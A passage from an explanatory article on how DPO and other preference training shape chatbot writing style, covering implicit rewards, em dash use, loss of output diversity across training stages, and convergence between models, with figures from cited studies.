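Z is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. The remaining term, β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), is the implicit reward. DPO uses it in the Bradley-Terry formula in place of a reward model's score. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the implicit reward ranks the two in the wrong order.

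Before training, the chatbot and the reference model are identical, so the implicit reward of every answer is zero. A stock phrase therefore gets no reward just because it is probable under the reference model. This avoids a problem with using raw likelihood as a score, which would favour typical answers from the start.

DPO does not correct for typicality in the raters' choices, however. If raters choose typical answers more often, the chatbot can fit those choices by making typical answers more probable than they were in the reference model. It can fit a style bonus in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an implicit reward can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. It can therefore represent a reward that includes both α and d.

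Suppose raters choose the styled answer in 52.5 percent of otherwise equal pairs. The training loss is lowest when the implicit reward gives the styled answer an advantage of 0.1. With a β of 0.05, the log-odds of the styled answer must rise by 0.1 / 0.05 = 2, which is the same 7.4-fold increase in the odds as before. Skipping the reward model therefore doesn't by itself make the chatbot less likely to acquire the style.

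To remove a preference for typical text, a developer would have to change the preference pairs or account for likelihood when fitting the raters' choices.

### Implicit rewards and individual tokens

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models that have a scoring layer with implicit reward models. Both kinds used the same starting models, preference data and loss function, and differed only in how they computed the reward. They can in principle represent the same preferences, but they may learn different things from a limited dataset.

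A scoring layer computes a reward from the hidden state, which may be similar for two answers that express the same idea in different words. When it is, raising the reward of one answer tends to raise the other's. An implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of specific tokens, and Razin and colleagues show mathematically that raising it for one answer can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it.

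The tests used six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. The implicit reward models were generally less accurate than the models with a scoring layer on the original test answers and on paraphrases or translations of them. On mathematics and code, they did about as well or better. Their weakness therefore seems to be related more to changes in wording than to changes in subject.

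Having to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them doesn't seem to explain why implicit reward models do worse. In another experiment, the researchers trained both kinds of model to recognise a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model couldn't write a single correct route, yet it was 99.3 percent accurate on new examples, compared with 98.0 percent for the model with a scoring layer.

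DPO's greater reliance on particular tokens could make it more likely to pick up a set phrase such as "rather than" and could keep that preference from spreading to other phrases with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues did not test specific style features, so both effects are hypotheses. Still, the style preferences of a reward model with a scoring layer may be a poor guide to those of a chatbot trained by DPO on the same pairs.

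### AI-like style before and after training

If a style bonus causes a habit, the habit should be more common in the preference-trained model than in the supervised checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that it was trained from. Many studies instead compare a base model with a finished chatbot, so their results combine the effects of every training stage in between.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* compares base models with their post-trained versions under unusually close controls. The researchers gave both sets of models the openings of human-written abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. They kept only continuations within 20 percent of the human continuation's length and screened the base models' continuations for broken text.

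For each word in a continuation, the researchers measured the length of the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing, these runs were longest on average in the human continuations, shorter in the base models', and shortest in the finished chatbots'. The AI detector Pangram flagged 98.5 percent of the chatbots' continuations and 9.2 percent of the base models'. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5 percent and 2.9 percent, respectively.

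Sharpening alone doesn't easily explain the shorter runs. It should favour phrases to which the base model gives high probability, and many of those would presumably also appear in a large collection of existing text. The result fits better with training that adds new habits, but those habits could have come from example answers or from a reward. Overlap doesn't measure likelihood, since a new sentence made of common words can be quite probable without sharing a long run of words with any earlier text.

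The detector results are harder to interpret. Companies presumably train their detectors mainly on text from finished chatbots, so a detector may recognise a base model's writing less well. The large gaps show that the two kinds of text differ, but not how much a reward contributed to the difference.

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that instruction and preference training don't significantly increase such habits. Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as headers, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in 1,000 outputs per model. The table gives the average ratio of a feature's rate in a model's outputs to its rate in a sample of mostly human-written text.

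| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

The averages more than doubled in three of the four models, and the high p-values mainly reflect how widely the ratios vary. In the instruction-tuned OLMo, headers were about 2,097 times as common as in the comparison text, which contributes 87 of the 24-feature average of 104.60. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, "delve into" contributes 7.4 of the average of 12.39. Because a few extreme ratios dominate the averages, the test could easily miss a consistent change in the other features. Comparing the logarithms of the ratios would reduce this problem.

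The result for Llama 3.1 8B is a reason not to assume that training always increases a style. The base version already used "delve into" far more often than the comparison text, so a phrase people associate with chatbots may not have come from preference training.

### Em dashes

Em dashes are a clearer example of a feature that can become rarer. Mahapatra's 13 models, a mix of base and finished models, used em dashes at an average of only 18.4 percent of the rate in the comparison text. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to write essays on ten topics. The base version used four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000 words, while the instruction-tuned version used none in 9,241 words. The number of headings, lists and other formatting features also fell, from 28 to 5.

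Four dashes is a small sample. If both versions used dashes at the same rate, all four would appear in the base version's text about 5 percent of the time, or more often if dashes tend to cluster. However, the two instruction-tuned Llama models in Freeburg's larger comparison also wrote about 40,000 words without an em dash, which makes it more likely that the habit really disappeared.

In that comparison, twelve chatbots wrote essays of about 1,000 words. Without any instructions about format, GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09 and the later GPT-5.4 used 1.43. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so none of these rates is unusual for a human writer.

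Freeburg attributes the differences mainly to fine-tuning, including preference training. That is plausible, but the companies also use different pretraining data. The base versions of GPT-4.1 and Claude are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether preference training increased those models' use of dashes or whether dashes were already common.

The formula allows at least two explanations for Llama. Its supervised training may have removed em dashes, leaving little for even a favourable reward to multiply. Or the reward may have penalised them, which would mean a negative d. A supervised checkpoint from before preference training would help distinguish between the two.

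In the open models with supervised checkpoints, the Mandarin "not X, but Y" became only slightly more common after preference training, and "rather than" ended up no more common than before. Open models may not represent commercial chatbots well, though, since the commercial ones Peng and colleagues tested used the Mandarin construction much more often.

### Loss of variety at each training stage

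If sharpening occurs, preference training should make a chatbot's answers to the same prompt more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this with checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

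| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both Think and Instruct, supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of diversity. DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think. Instruct had more diversity when DPO began, but the preference pairs also differed, so the starting point may not be the only reason. The reinforcement learning stage used checkable rewards and no KL penalty, so the formula for the best policy doesn't apply to it.

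DPO slightly increased diversity on three mathematics and coding tasks in Think and on one mathematics task in Instruct. Sharpening alone would concentrate probability on fewer answers, so another part of the preference data probably had a stronger effect on these tasks. For example, the chosen answers may have used methods that the supervised model rarely tried.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four chatbots on survey responses and on people's solutions to programming problems. They compared the similarity between two chatbot answers with that between two human answers, as a ratio where 1 meant human-like variety. On the programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before training, and training moved them towards 1 from both directions. Olmo 3 Think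 may therefore have lost so much variety because two other language models wrote most of its example answers. Karouzos and colleagues also favour this explanation.

Diversity of meaning and diversity of wording can also change in opposite directions. For story prompts, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in Think, but a measure of varied word use rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Pure sharpening should make wording more repetitive as well. However, the researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which favours probable words more than the 1.0 recommended by the base model's developers. This may have made the base model's stories unusually repetitive, so part of the rise in varied wording may be an artefact of the temperature setting.

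### Similarity between chatbots

Preference training can make different chatbots more alike in what they say without giving them the same style. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 at three stages of training. The average distance between the two models' answers, measured mainly by meaning, fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning.

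The models' styles converged less consistently. By the end of training, the models differed more than before in their use of headers and in how they opened and closed an answer, but less in their number of list items. Many of these differences first became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning.

The formula shows that the same reward could have driven the models apart, as could different rewards. Suppose one supervised model uses headers in 5 percent of its answers and another in 40 percent. A bonus that multiplies the odds by 7.4 raises these shares to 28 and 83 percent, so the gap grows from 35 to 55 points. A bonus that multiplies the odds by 100 would raise them to 84 and 99 percent, and the gap would shrink to about 14 points.

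Growing or shrinking differences between chatbots therefore don't by themselves show whether there is a shared style preference. To test whether a reward caused the change, a researcher could measure how often each model uses headers before and after DPO, multiply the change in log-odds by β, and compare the result with raters' preference for headers in the training pairs. Adding base-model likelihoods to that comparison would show how much of the preference was for predictable text.
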